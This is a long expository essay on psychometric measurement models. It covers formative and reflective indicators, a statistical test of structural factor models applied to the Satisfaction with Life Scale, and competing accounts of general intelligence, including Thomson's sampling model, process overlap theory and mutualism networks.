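A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, so the arrows run from the scores to the component, as in a formative model. The scores determine the component completely, so Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, classify principal component analysis as a formative model without an error term.

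A principal component is calculated from test scores, so it can't explain them. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, accuses personality researchers of overlooking this. Principal component analyses of many personality scales often produce five components, the "Big Five", which some researchers describe as biologically based tendencies that cause behaviour. To test that claim, they would need at least a reflective model. In 1996, McCrae and colleagues fitted one with five factors to tests that psychologists had designed around the five components. The model fitted badly, and McCrae and colleagues blamed the method rather than the five factors.

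Borsboom is right that the components alone don't support the causal claim, but the bad fit doesn't refute it either. Reflective models of this kind usually let each scale depend on only one or a few of the factors, and that restriction can make a model fit badly even when the factors are real causes.

### Is formative measurement a fallacy?

Edwards and Bagozzi regarded formative models as legitimate for some purposes, but by 2011 Edwards had changed his mind and recommended abandoning them. One of his arguments is that a measure is a score, such as the number a respondent writes down when asked about income. That number can't raise anyone's status, because it only records money already earned. The money itself can raise status, but the number is then a fallible indicator of the money, which makes it reflective.

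Edwards also argues that a formative variable is ambiguous. No competent survey designer would ask managers for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody could tell what four out of seven meant. The sum of three separate ratings is ambiguous in the same way. Knowing the weights doesn't fully remove the ambiguity, because each component's influence on the sum also depends on its variance. If three uncorrelated components have equal weights and variances of 1, 1 and 4, the third accounts for two thirds of the variance of their sum.

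Another objection is that a cause has to be distinct from its effect. If status is by definition made up of income, education and occupation, income is part of status, and a part doesn't cause the whole.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, reply to seven common criticisms, several of which Edwards also makes. They hold that a variable can exist independently of its formative indicators, and that researchers have to use theory to settle which way the causation runs. Bollen and Bauldry had already distinguished causal indicators from composite indicators, which helps this defence. Causal indicators, such as the illnesses in their health example, belong to a single concept and have real effects on a latent variable, which other things also affect. Composite indicators are merely combined in a weighted sum. They need have nothing in common, and the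 researcher can choose the weights for convenience. Bollen and Bauldry think that critics have faulted causal indicators for properties that belong to composites.

I think this distinction answers the part-whole objection for causal indicators but not for composites. Edwards is right about scores, but this weakens the case for causal indicators less than it seems to. Edwards proposes treating recorded income as a reflective indicator of actual income, and actual income as a cause of status. Income is still a cause of status in that model, so a defender of causal indicators can accept the correction, which also improves the treatment of measurement error.

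What remains is the question of whether status is anything over and above its components. Suppose two people have the same income, schooling and occupation. If one of them could still have higher status, $\zeta$ has something real to describe, and direct measures should pick it up. Edwards suggests asking people how high up the social ladder they are. If the two people must have the same status, "status" is only a label for the three components, and Edwards recommends removing it from the model and studying the components jointly. (Some psychologists regard IQ as a label of this kind.)

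### Interpretational confounding

The weights in a formative model depend on which outcomes the researcher includes, so the variable's meaning can depend on those outcomes too. In 1976, Burt called this interpretational confounding, where the meaning an unobserved variable gets from estimation differs from the meaning the researcher intended.

The shift can be large. Suppose that income and education are uncorrelated and have the same variance. One researcher estimates socioeconomic status using the value of people's houses and cars as outcomes. Income affects both outcomes three times as strongly as education does, so the estimated weights on income and education are in the ratio 3:1, and "status" is mostly income. Another researcher uses the number of books people own and how often they visit museums. Education affects these five times as strongly as income does, so the ratio is 1:5, and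 "status" is mostly education. The researchers started with the same indicators and the same concept, but their weighted sums correlate at only about 0.50.

In 1972, Heise noticed a problem with variables that are made up of their indicators. Such a variable is "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable in the analysis" (Heise, quoted in Edwards), so nobody can turn the results of one analysis into a general scale.

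Bollen (2007) argues that the confounding comes from a misspecified model and too little data to reveal the misspecification, not from formative indicators. In his view, it doesn't occur with either type of indicator if the model is correct. The invented example supports this view. If income and education affected everything through one variable, the ratio of their effects would be the same for every outcome. The ratio is 3:1 for houses and 1:5 for books, so there is no such variable, and a model with all four outcomes would fit badly. Each researcher's model fits only because its two outcomes are alike.

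So Bollen seems to be right about the source of the problem, but formative models are more exposed to it. With three or more reflective indicators, the correlations among the indicators largely fix the loadings. Such correlations don't fix formative weights, which depend on the outcomes the researcher chose. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, 2007) to use reflective measures whenever possible. But a researcher can't make a variable reflective just by drawing the arrows from the factor to the indicators. The researcher also needs some evidence that the scores depend on the factor in the way the model assumes.

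### Testing the reflective reading

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2022) shows how to get such evidence without observing the factor. The paper first distinguishes two models that researchers tend to confuse. The basic factor model is just the one-factor equation, meant to account for the correlations among the indicators. The structural factor model adds that the indicators are linked to other variables only through the factor. The indicators affect nothing else, and anything that affects them does so by changing the factor.

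Researchers usually check the basic model and then assume the structural one. They find that one factor fits, add up the item scores, and study the causes and effects of the total. But the basic model can fit perfectly even if each item, or whatever underlies it, has its own effect on the outcome.

The structural model makes a prediction that the basic model doesn't. Let $Z$ be any other variable, such as a treatment or a later outcome. If $Z$ is connected with the indicators only through the factor, then $Z$ tells us nothing more about an indicator once we know the factor's value. The expected value of indicator $i$ among people with $Z = z$ is therefore

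$$E(X_i \mid Z=z) = E\big[\,E(X_i \mid \eta)\,\big|\, Z=z\big] = \lambda_i\, E(\eta \mid Z=z).$$

The first step averages over the values that the factor takes in this group. The second uses the equation of the basic model, with every variable scaled to mean zero. The same reasoning for indicator $j$ gives $E(X_j \mid Z=z) = \lambda_j\, E(\eta \mid Z=z)$. Multiplying the first result by $\lambda_j$ and the second by $\lambda_i$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so

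$$\lambda_j\, E(X_i \mid Z=z) = \lambda_i\, E(X_j \mid Z=z).$$

The unobserved factor has dropped out, leaving a relation between loadings and group averages, all of which researchers can estimate. Subtracting one group's equation from another's shows that differences between groups satisfy the same relation.

Suppose two indicators have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, and a randomised treatment raises the first by 0.4. If the treatment works only through the factor, it must have raised the factor by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and so must raise the second indicator by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the second indicator also rises by 0.4, the two indicators imply different changes in the factor, 0.5 and 1.0, and the structural model is false. The model is also false if a treatment changes one indicator but not the other. For example, a diet can narrow the waist without shortening the arms, which could show that physical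 size isn't a structural factor behind body measurements.

The condition holds whether $Z$ is a treatment, an outcome, or a variable that merely shares a cause with the factor. Researchers don't need to remove confounding before they apply it, because under the structural model even a confounded association must reach the indicators through the factor and so must be proportional to the loadings.

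Suppose the four tests have loadings 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and an outcome depends on everything the first test measures, including the skill specific to it, so that the outcome equals the first test score plus noise. The outcome's covariances with the four tests are then 1, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.40. Divided by the loadings, they become 1.25, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The structural model is violated because it requires all four numbers to be equal. A researcher who looked only at the total score would find that it predicts the outcome and would probably attribute this to the general ability.

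VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also point out that a treatment can change the factor structure itself if it bypasses the factor. In the example of the same four tests, coaching a random half of the population might raise their scores on the first two tests by one standard deviation each. The correlation between these two tests would then rise from 0.56 to about 0.65, and their correlations with the other tests would fall. The three products in the tetrad equations, all 0.168 before the coaching, would become 0.194, 0.134 and 0.134, so a single factor would no longer fit, whereas it would still fit if the coaching had worked by raising the factor.

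### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt apply their test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, one of the most widely used measures of well-being, which Diener and colleagues published in 1985. People rate five statements from 1 to 7, and researchers add up the ratings. Factor analyses had suggested that a single factor accounts for much of the variation in the answers.

Kim and colleagues had used the scale with 12,998 participants in an American study of older adults. Over four years, people in the top third for life satisfaction had 0.74 times the risk of dying of people in the bottom third, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 0.87. This is after adjustment for a long list of possible confounders, including age, wealth, illnesses and depressive symptoms. Kim and colleagues also analysed the five items separately:

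| Item, shortened | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Life is close to my ideal | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| Conditions of life are excellent | 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.95 |
| Satisfied with my life | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| Have the important things I want | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.99 |
| Would change almost nothing | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.16 |

The last item, about regret, has almost no association with mortality. Unequal risk ratios don't violate the condition by themselves, because an item with a low loading should have a weaker association. But the regret item would have to be nearly unrelated to the factor to explain a ratio of 0.98, and psychologists wouldn't normally keep such an item in a scale they built by factor analysis. However, its confidence interval overlaps with the others, so the table alone isn't enough to tell whether the condition is violated.

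The formal test compares the average answers of those who later died and those who survived on each of the five items. Under the structural model, the loadings and a single number, the difference in the factor between the two groups, determine all five differences. That leaves four restrictions to test. If they held, the test statistic would be around 4. It was 57.25, and the probability of a value at least this high under the structural model is about one in 90 billion.

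This is strong evidence that the answers aren't all related to mortality through one factor, as the model requires them to be. The items probably measure different aspects of satisfaction, some of which are more closely related to survival than others. The result doesn't show that the answers themselves affect mortality, since filling in a questionnaire doesn't change how long someone lives. It also doesn't support a formative model with a single variable, because such a model has its own proportionality restrictions, as the example with houses and books showed. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still think the scale is a reasonable summary of how satisfied people are, and that whether regret belongs in the summary is a conceptual question.

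A single factor could still lie behind all five answers, because the derivation's assumption that each item rises in a straight line with the factor may be wrong. Perhaps only very satisfied people agree with a statement as extreme as "would change almost nothing." If mortality differs mainly between miserable and moderately satisfied people, this item would hardly register the difference.

VanderWeele's slides for a talk, *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, include a simulation that shows how much curvature of this kind can matter. VanderWeele simulated 1,000 people with six indicators of a single variable, each with a loading of 0.9, then cut off the low values of three indicators and the high values of the other three. The one-factor model failed overwhelmingly and a two-factor model fitted well, although only one variable had generated the data. In the same slides,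 VanderWeele concludes from the mortality result that no single latent construct underlies the life satisfaction scale. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the test rejects the combination of one factor, straight-line relations and no other pathways, but doesn't show which of the three is wrong.

Passing the test would also be inconclusive. If $Z$ is only weakly related to all the items, the differences are all close to zero and the condition holds trivially. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt suggest testing many outcomes and treatments, and accepting the structural model as an approximation only if it passes most of these tests. Until then, they recommend analysing items one at a time as well as using the total. Results are easiest to interpret when the treatments are randomised. Psychologists have relatively few randomised treatments aimed at a specific latent variable,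 whereas interpretability researchers can readily steer a network along a direction.

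## Is general intelligence a cause of test scores or a summary of them?

Psychologists have studied general intelligence longer and in more detail than any other latent variable. If evidence can settle whether a factor causes its indicators or only summarizes them, it should be able to do so for general intelligence.

### Spearman's factor and Thomson's dice

Spearman's 1904 data included school marks and scores on a test of telling musical pitches apart, and all the measures correlated positively. Marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with marks in French and, more surprisingly, at 0.66 with pitch discrimination. Researchers have since found the same pattern in hundreds of datasets, with tests as different as vocabulary and mental rotation. They call it the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway, in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), describe it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.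 Psychologists extract a general factor, called g, from these correlations. It usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in a diverse set of tests.

When every correlation in a table is positive, it is always possible to extract a general factor on which every test loads positively, as Krijnen proved in 2004. The existence of g in this statistical sense is therefore not a further discovery, and the positive manifold is what needs explaining. Spearman's one-factor model is a stronger hypothesis, that g alone accounts for the correlations. It fails for large sets of tests, because vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. Modern models add group factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and use g to account for the correlations between them.

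In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can follow Spearman's pattern without a general ability behind them. Thomson used dice, but a simpler version uses a large pool of $N$ independent mental elements, which Thomson called bonds. Each element has a variance of one across people. Test $i$ draws on a random share $p_i$ of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their values on those elements.

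The variance of test $i$ is then $N p_i$. Two tests have about $N p_i p_j$ elements in common, and each shared element adds one to their covariance. Their correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i}\,\sqrt{N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}.$$

A test that draws 64% of the elements and one that draws 36% therefore correlate at 0.48. This is the product of 0.8 and 0.6, the square roots of the two shares, so $\sqrt{p_i}$ acts as a loading. Four tests with shares of 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% have the same six correlations as the earlier example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so the tetrad equations hold and the one-factor model fits. Yet only about 3% of the elements are common to all four tests, and if ten tests drew 36% each, almost none would be common to all ten.

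In Thomson's model, the sum of all $N$ elements behaves like Spearman's factor. It correlates with test $i$ at $\sqrt{p_i}$, and among people with the same sum, the tests are uncorrelated. But this sum is a summary of the elements. It can rise only if some of them rise, and a change in one element affects only the tests that draw on it. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, who extended Thomson's model in 2009, concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" accounts from the correlations.

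### Gould's charge of reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that believers in g were guilty of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a thing. In his view, they had calculated a factor from a table of correlations and then treated it as something in people's heads. Thomson's model shows how easy it could be to make this mistake.

The best answer to Gould's charge of reification is that scientists routinely posit unobserved causes. Mendel went well beyond his data when he inferred hereditary factors from the ratios of traits in pea plants, and he was right, though it took decades to find out what those factors were made of. Reification is a mistake only if the thing doesn't exist, or if people stop testing whether it does. The charge is fair against anyone who infers a general ability from factor analysis alone, but it gives no reason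 to think that the ability doesn't exist.

Gould also pointed out that psychologists can rotate the factors so that g disappears and several separate abilities take its place. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a set of uncorrelated abilities in 1938. But the abilities turned out to correlate positively with each other, as test scores do.

### Evidence for a cause

In 2004, Johnson and colleagues compared the general factors from three separate batteries of tests taken by the same 436 adults. The factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. If g merely reflected a psychologist's choice of tests, different batteries should produce different general factors.

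This is good evidence that g isn't arbitrary, but Thomson's model predicts the same result. If two batteries draw at random from one pool, the general factor of each is the sum of the entire pool, so the two factors correlate perfectly. Estimated factor scores would correlate less, because each battery measures the sum with some error. The tests in each battery also have to be diverse, since an all-verbal battery would draw on only part of the pool.

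Another argument that g is a cause is that it predicts how people's lives go. *Attention control and process overlap theory* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2022) lists academic achievement, job performance and income among the outcomes g predicts, along with relationship satisfaction and mortality, which it predicts less strongly. But a summary can also predict outcomes, as socioeconomic status does. Suppose that performance in some job draws on 25% of Thomson's elements. It would correlate at 0.5 with the sum of all the elements, but at only 0.4 with a test that draws on 64% of them. The general factor would then predict job performance better than any of the tests, even though only the separate elements are causes.

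Genetic studies look more promising, because test scores can't affect people's genes. In 2021, De la Fuente and colleagues used genomic structural equation modelling to analyse seven cognitive tests, with between about 11,000 and 332,000 people per test. The method uses studies that relate common genetic variants across the genome to each test to estimate how far the genetic influences on different tests overlap, and then fits a factor model to the resulting genetic correlations. A genetic general factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in each test, ranging from 9% to 95% across the tests.

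These results show that many of the same genetic variants affect different tests. But a table of positive genetic correlations is another positive manifold, and Thomson's argument applies to it too. In 2001 Anderson proposed a version of that argument in which the elements are genes. Any complex task needs many neurons to work together, and many genes affect how those neurons develop. Any two such tasks therefore share some of their genetic causes.

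Researchers can also examine genetic variants one at a time. If a variant acts through g, its effects on the tests should be proportional to their loadings, the condition that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt derived for structural factors. Genomic structural equation modelling includes a test of this kind, which can separate variants with a general pattern of effects from those that affect particular tests. But a variant could pass without acting through a general ability. In Thomson's model, a variant that slightly strengthened every element would also raise each standardised score in proportion to the test's loading, $\sqrt{p_i}$. Passing therefore does not show whether a variant acts on one general ability or on many separate elements at once.

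### The missing process

If g is a cause, it should be possible to say what it is. Researchers have looked for it in simple tasks such as reacting to a light. Nearly all of these correlate with IQ, but at less than 0.30. A 2000 review by Detterman found that these tasks hardly correlate with each other. Each is related to a different part of g, and they explain much of it only when combined. This is what we would expect if g combined several independent processes. Measures of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while working on something else, have much higher correlations, up to 0.80, but working memory also has several components.

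Brain research hasn't provided a simple answer either. Damage to the frontal lobes can severely impair reasoning about new problems while leaving vocabulary intact. Other injuries and developmental disorders impair spatial ability but not verbal skills, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this couldn't happen if people used one general ability for all these tasks. They also cite brain imaging research in which the regions related to g depended on the tests used to measure it, even though general factors from different test batteries are statistically almost identical.

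A defender of g can reply that the injuries affect only the specific abilities. Arthur Jensen, one of g's main defenders, denied that g was a mental process and suggested that it reflects how fast the brain carries out all its processes. Evidence from brain damage is weaker against this view, because a property of the whole brain can affect every test without being an ability that people use. But the known candidates for such a property explain little of the variance in g. The integrity of the brain's white matter, which connects distant regions, accounts for about 10%.

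### Schooling and rising scores

Interventions are more informative than correlations. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten different cognitive tests at about 70. More years of education went with higher scores at 70, even among people with the same score at 11. The researchers compared models in which education affects test scores only by raising g, only by affecting particular tests directly, or in both ways. The model with only direct effects fitted best.

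Schooling was not randomly assigned, so something else, such as the jobs that education leads to, may explain part of the association. The result also leaves open whether g exists, since a general ability could be real and hard to change while schooling affects other things the tests measure. But the result undermines the structural reading of IQ, which holds that anything that raises the scores must do so by raising g.

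The long rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect, points the same way. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 points per generation on tests of abstract reasoning such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete a pattern of shapes. On vocabulary and mental arithmetic, the gains were only two or three points in half a century. Yet vocabulary tests and Raven's matrices both load on g at around 0.8. If a rise in g had caused the gains, they should have been about equally large on both tests.

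Scores could also rise while the correlations between tests weaken. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, looked for this in three Austrian samples, totalling 1,392 people, who took the same test in about 2005, in 2011 and in 2018. Scores on all six subtests rose by 0.66 to 0.91 standard deviations over the period. The measure of how well a single factor accounts for the subtests fell from 0.908 to 0.892. The average gap between a person's standardised numerical and verbal scores grew from 0.60 to 0.67. If the scores are normally distributed, this means that the correlation between them fell from about 0.72 to 0.65.

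The trend is consistent but weak. The confidence intervals for the first measure overlap, and about 34% of the 2005 sample had qualified for university, compared with 58% of the 2018 sample, so this difference may explain some of the rise in scores. A related Austrian study from 2024, which covered up to 19 years, found a statistically significant decline of up to 7%. But *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic change among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016, although most of their scores rose. These people had passed a strict selection, which narrows the range of ability and makes any change in correlations harder to detect.

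Even a well-established decline wouldn't refute a common cause. Two tests with loadings of 0.6 correlate at 0.36. If the variance of general ability fell by 20%, the correlation would drop to 0.31 without any change in how ability affects the tests. Better nutrition and schooling for the worst-off children could have this effect. The decline would, however, rule out the idea that g explains the same share of the differences between people in every population.

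### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway developed process overlap theory to explain both the positive manifold and the failure to find a single process behind it. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes, but they also specify which ones. The most widely shared are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, updating information in memory and suppressing an obvious but wrong response. Verbal and spatial processes matter mainly for tests with verbal or spatial content.

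One example is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the possible continuations. The obvious answer, 16, isn't among them. The test-taker has to give up doubling and notice that the differences could be 2, 4 and 6, which gives 14. The item looks numerical, but a person can easily fail it by sticking to the first rule. Shape puzzles often require abandoning a first rule too, and the theory attributes the correlation between the two kinds of test to this shared demand.

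The theory also differs from Thomson's model in how the processes combine. Thomson added them up, so a strength in one could make up for a weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain, such as the verbal or the executive domain, but not between domains. The probability that person $p$ answers item $i$ correctly is

$$P(U_{pi}=1) = \prod_{l=1}^{D} \frac{e^{\sum_{m} a_{il}(\Theta_{plm} - b_{il})}}{1 + e^{\sum_{m} a_{il}(\Theta_{plm} - b_{il})}} .$$

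Here $\Theta_{plm}$ is the person's level on process $m$ in domain $l$, $b_{il}$ is the item's difficulty in that domain, and $a_{il}$ is how sharply success depends on the person's level. Each fraction gives the probability of meeting the item's demands in one domain. It resembles the Rasch model, which lacks $a_{il}$ because it assumes that success depends equally sharply on ability for every item. The fractions are multiplied across all $D$ domains because the person has to meet the item's demands in every domain.

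Suppose that answering a test item correctly requires passing both an executive part and a verbal part, and that people pass each part with a probability of 0.88 if they are strong in that ability and 0.12 if they are weak. Moving from weak to strong verbal ability then raises the chance of a correct answer from about 11% to 77% for someone with strong executive processes, but only from about 1% to 11% for someone with weak ones. Executive processes are therefore a bottleneck. When they are weak, people fail verbal and spatial items for the same reason, and their specific abilities have little effect on their scores.

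Process overlap theory explains why tests correlate more strongly among people with low scores than among people with high scores, a finding that goes back to Spearman. It could also explain a weakening positive manifold in a population whose executive processes are improving. Thomson's model does not easily explain why repeating digits backwards has a higher loading on g than repeating them forwards, since the two tasks seem to use much the same elements. In process overlap theory, the backward task has the higher loading because it makes greater executive demands.

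No single process has to be involved in every test. Kan, van der Maas and Kievit confirmed this in 2016 by simulating test scores according to the theory, with no process common to all the tests. A standard factor model with a strong general factor fitted the simulated data, so the theory can produce everything that factor analysts usually take as evidence for g.

### g as an index

Kovacs and Conway conclude that g is a formative variable. They accept that specific abilities such as spatial ability are real causes of test scores, but in their model g results from these abilities. IQ is then an index of cognitive performance, comparable to socioeconomic status. It can be very useful for prediction, but saying that people do well on tests because of their high g would be like saying that they have a high income because of their high socioeconomic status.

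The choice affects how researchers interpret other results. In *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021) analysed data from 278 students who had taken two tests of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, and who had mathematics, English and reading scores from the ACT, an American college admission test. Earlier researchers had fitted a reflective g to part of the same data and concluded that understanding others depends on little more than general intelligence. Navarro and colleagues used a formative g, which let them see how much each ACT score contributed, and traced the relationship largely to the ACT's language tests. One of the two tests of understanding others asks people to choose the word that best describes the emotion in a pair of eyes, so vocabulary may matter for that reason alone.

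Burgoyne and colleagues object that process overlap theory doesn't require a formative g. If executive processes cause performance on all kinds of tests and make the scores correlate, a model with arrows from g to the abilities seems natural. They also ask why fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge, should count as real when g doesn't. In Kovacs and Conway's own model, g and fluid reasoning both consist of executive processes and correlate almost perfectly.

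Kovacs and Conway argued that g and fluid reasoning differ because working memory correlates with fluid reasoning at 0.72 to 0.85 but with g at only 0.48. This argument isn't convincing. Two variables that correlate perfectly must have the same correlation with any third variable, so the estimates can't all be right for the same factors. Frontal lobe damage is better evidence that g and fluid reasoning differ, because it impairs fluid reasoning much more than knowledge.

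The dispute is partly about words, but its central question is empirical. If one executive ability affects all the tests, g could be that ability, and it would be a cause of the scores. If several independent executive processes each affect only some of the tests, g is a summary of the scores.

### One executive ability or several?

Burgoyne and colleagues favour a single ability they call attention control, which means staying focused on what matters for a task and ignoring what doesn't. They analysed data from 399 adults on attention control, working memory, fluid reasoning and telling sounds apart. When they fitted a general factor above these four abilities, attention control loaded on it at 0.98, and the others loaded between 0.72 and 0.81.

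This may be the missing process, but the battery contained no tests of vocabulary or general knowledge, so its general factor may be narrower than the usual g. Attention control also didn't fully explain the correlations between the other three abilities. Holding it fixed reduced the correlation between fluid reasoning and telling sounds apart from 0.58 to about zero, as expected if attention control is the common cause. But the correlation between working memory and fluid reasoning fell only from 0.70 to 0.37. The correlation between working memory and telling sounds apart went from 0.38 to −0.48, and the researchers had no explanation for this change.

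Vocabulary is a problem for both accounts. In *More Than “Just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) point out that vocabulary and knowledge tests often have the highest g loadings of any individual tests, though knowing what a word means takes little executive effort. People with better executive processes might learn more words over the years, but a long-term study by Ferrer and McArdle (2004) didn't find that fluid reasoning drove the growth of knowledge. Sarraf and colleagues propose two general factors, a cause linked to fluid reasoning and a summary linked to knowledge. They rely partly on four genetic studies, in which genetic influences that bypass the general factor were stronger for knowledge tests than for reasoning tests. These influences show that genes can affect scores without acting through g, but they could be separate effects on particular tests rather than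 signs of a second general factor.

*Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether g is made up of several independent processes. The 228 participants took tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed, along with three reaction-time tasks. One task required them to ignore distracting arrows, another to stay alert for a target letter, and the third to make simple choices quickly. If g is made up of independent processes, measures of different processes should each explain a different part of it.

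The three measures, two of attention and one of decision speed, each correlated with g, but none explained any of the variance in g beyond what the others explained. A single factor behind all three had a standardised effect of −0.52 on g (negative because slower responses went with lower scores), or about 27% of the variance. This looks more like one shared influence than several independent ones, although three measures are a small sample of the processes that might matter.

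The shared influence also can't be the main source of the positive manifold in these data. Among people with the same memory score, reasoning and mental speed correlated at 0.44, and also holding all three reaction-time measures fixed reduced this only to 0.42. Kovacs and Conway allow for other sources of the correlations, such as different abilities strengthening one another as children develop.

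## Can correlated scores arise with no common cause at all?

The accounts of general intelligence discussed so far attribute the correlations between tests to something the tests share, either one ability or a set of overlapping processes. Scores could also correlate because the things they measure influence one another directly, with no latent variable causing them all. Psychometricians call this kind of explanation a network model. Psychologists have developed these models most fully for symptoms of mental disorders and for cognitive abilities.

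### Symptoms that trigger one another

On the traditional view, depression is a latent variable that causes insomnia, tiredness and low self-esteem. Cramer, Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2010 that these symptoms cause each other, and Borsboom and Cramer developed the idea in a 2013 review. Someone who sleeps badly has little energy the next day, gets less done, thinks less of themselves, and then lies awake brooding about it. On this view, depression is a state of the whole set of symptoms, as a traffic jam is a state of a set of cars.

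Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, describe such a system with the Ising model, which physicists use to explain magnetism. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a person has symptom $i$ and −1 if not. The probability of a whole pattern of symptoms is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \tau_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \omega_{ij}\, x_i x_j\Big).$$

The threshold $\tau_i$ (tau) is symptom $i$'s own tendency to be present. The link $\omega_{ij}$ (omega) is positive if symptoms $i$ and $j$ tend to be in the same state, and zero if neither affects the other. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

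In one of their examples, three symptoms form a chain, with a link of 0.5 between the first and second and another of 0.5 between the second and third. Every threshold is −0.1. Under this model, the probability of having no symptoms is 35% and the probability of having all three is 19%, while none of the six mixed patterns exceeds 11%. The first and third symptoms are not directly linked, but they correlate at about 0.21 because both are linked to the second. Among people who all have the second symptom, this correlation vanishes. If a latent common cause produced the correlations instead, holding one observed symptom fixed would not completely remove the correlation between the other two.

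If the links are weak, it takes something like the death of a spouse to make a person depressed. Epskamp and colleagues point out that if the links are strong, the system has a tipping point, and one annoying phone call may be enough. The usual latent variable models don't predict this tipping point.

### Abilities that help one another grow

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) offers a similar explanation of the positive manifold, called mutualism. It compares the mind to a lake. Measures of water quality and of the variety of plants and animals could correlate across many lakes because the parts of a healthy lake sustain each other, and an ecologist could still extract a general factor of lake quality from them. Abilities may sustain each other too. For example, a better short-term memory helps children develop better strategies, which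 let them use their memory more efficiently.

The model borrows its equations from population biology. Let $x_i$ be the level of ability $i$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\Big(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\Big) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i} .$$

The first term is ordinary logistic growth. The ability grows quickly at first, at a rate set by $a_i$, and levels off at $K_i$, a limit that depends on resources such as the size of the relevant brain systems. The second term adds the growth due to the other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ supports ability $i$. Growth rates, limits and starting levels vary from person to person, while the couplings $M_{ij}$ are the same for everyone.

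Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing it by $a_i x_i / K_i$ gives

$$K_i - x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j = 0 ,$$

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the support from the others. In matrix form, with zeros on the diagonal of $M$, this is $x = K + Mx$, and therefore

$$x = (I - M)^{-1}K .$$

Take two abilities whose limits are independent and have the same variance, and let each support the other with strength $c$. The solution is

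$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + cK_2}{1-c^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{cK_1 + K_2}{1-c^2}.$$

Both final levels now depend on both limits. If the limits have variance $\sigma^2$, each ability has variance $(1+c^2)\sigma^2/(1-c^2)^2$, and the covariance between them is $2c\,\sigma^2/(1-c^2)^2$. Their correlation is the ratio of the two:

$$r = \frac{2c}{1+c^2}.$$

For $c = 0.3$ this is 0.55, although nothing that differs between people affects both abilities from the outside.

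With more abilities, much weaker couplings are enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent limits and every coupling set to 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. When they set the couplings to 0.08 within each of four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups, the data fitted a model with four group factors and a general factor above them, like the models psychologists use for real intelligence tests. The positive manifold also remained when about a fifth of the couplings were negative.

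In these simulations, the general factor roughly tracks the sum of a person's limits. Two people can have the same sum, one because of exceptional memory and the other because of exceptional language ability. If g arises this way, a search for a single biological property behind it would fail, as such searches have so far.

The simulation shows only that mutualism could produce the positive manifold. The result is also sensitive to the strength of the couplings between abilities, which nobody has measured. With 16 abilities and equal couplings, the formula gives a correlation of 0.07 for couplings of 0.02, 0.51 for couplings of 0.05, and 0.87 for couplings of 0.06. Above about 0.067, the abilities grow without limit. Proponents of mutualism therefore need to explain why real couplings fall within a fairly narrow range.

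The mutualism model makes a prediction about development that theories of g don't obviously make. In the model, final levels don't depend on starting levels or growth rates, so infant scores should correlate only weakly with adult scores, and the correlation should strengthen as children approach their final levels. Bayley reported this pattern in 1949. Tests from the first three years of life were essentially uncorrelated with scores at 18, but the correlations became high between 11 and 18. A defender of g can reply that infant tests measure different things from tests for teenagers.

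### Why fit can't settle the matter

The simulation with equal couplings implies the same correlations as a one-factor model in which every loading is about 0.71, so we could not tell the two apart from test scores, however large the sample. Epskamp and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for binary variables, and Marsman and colleagues also set it out in a 2018 article. The proof of the simplest case takes only a few lines.

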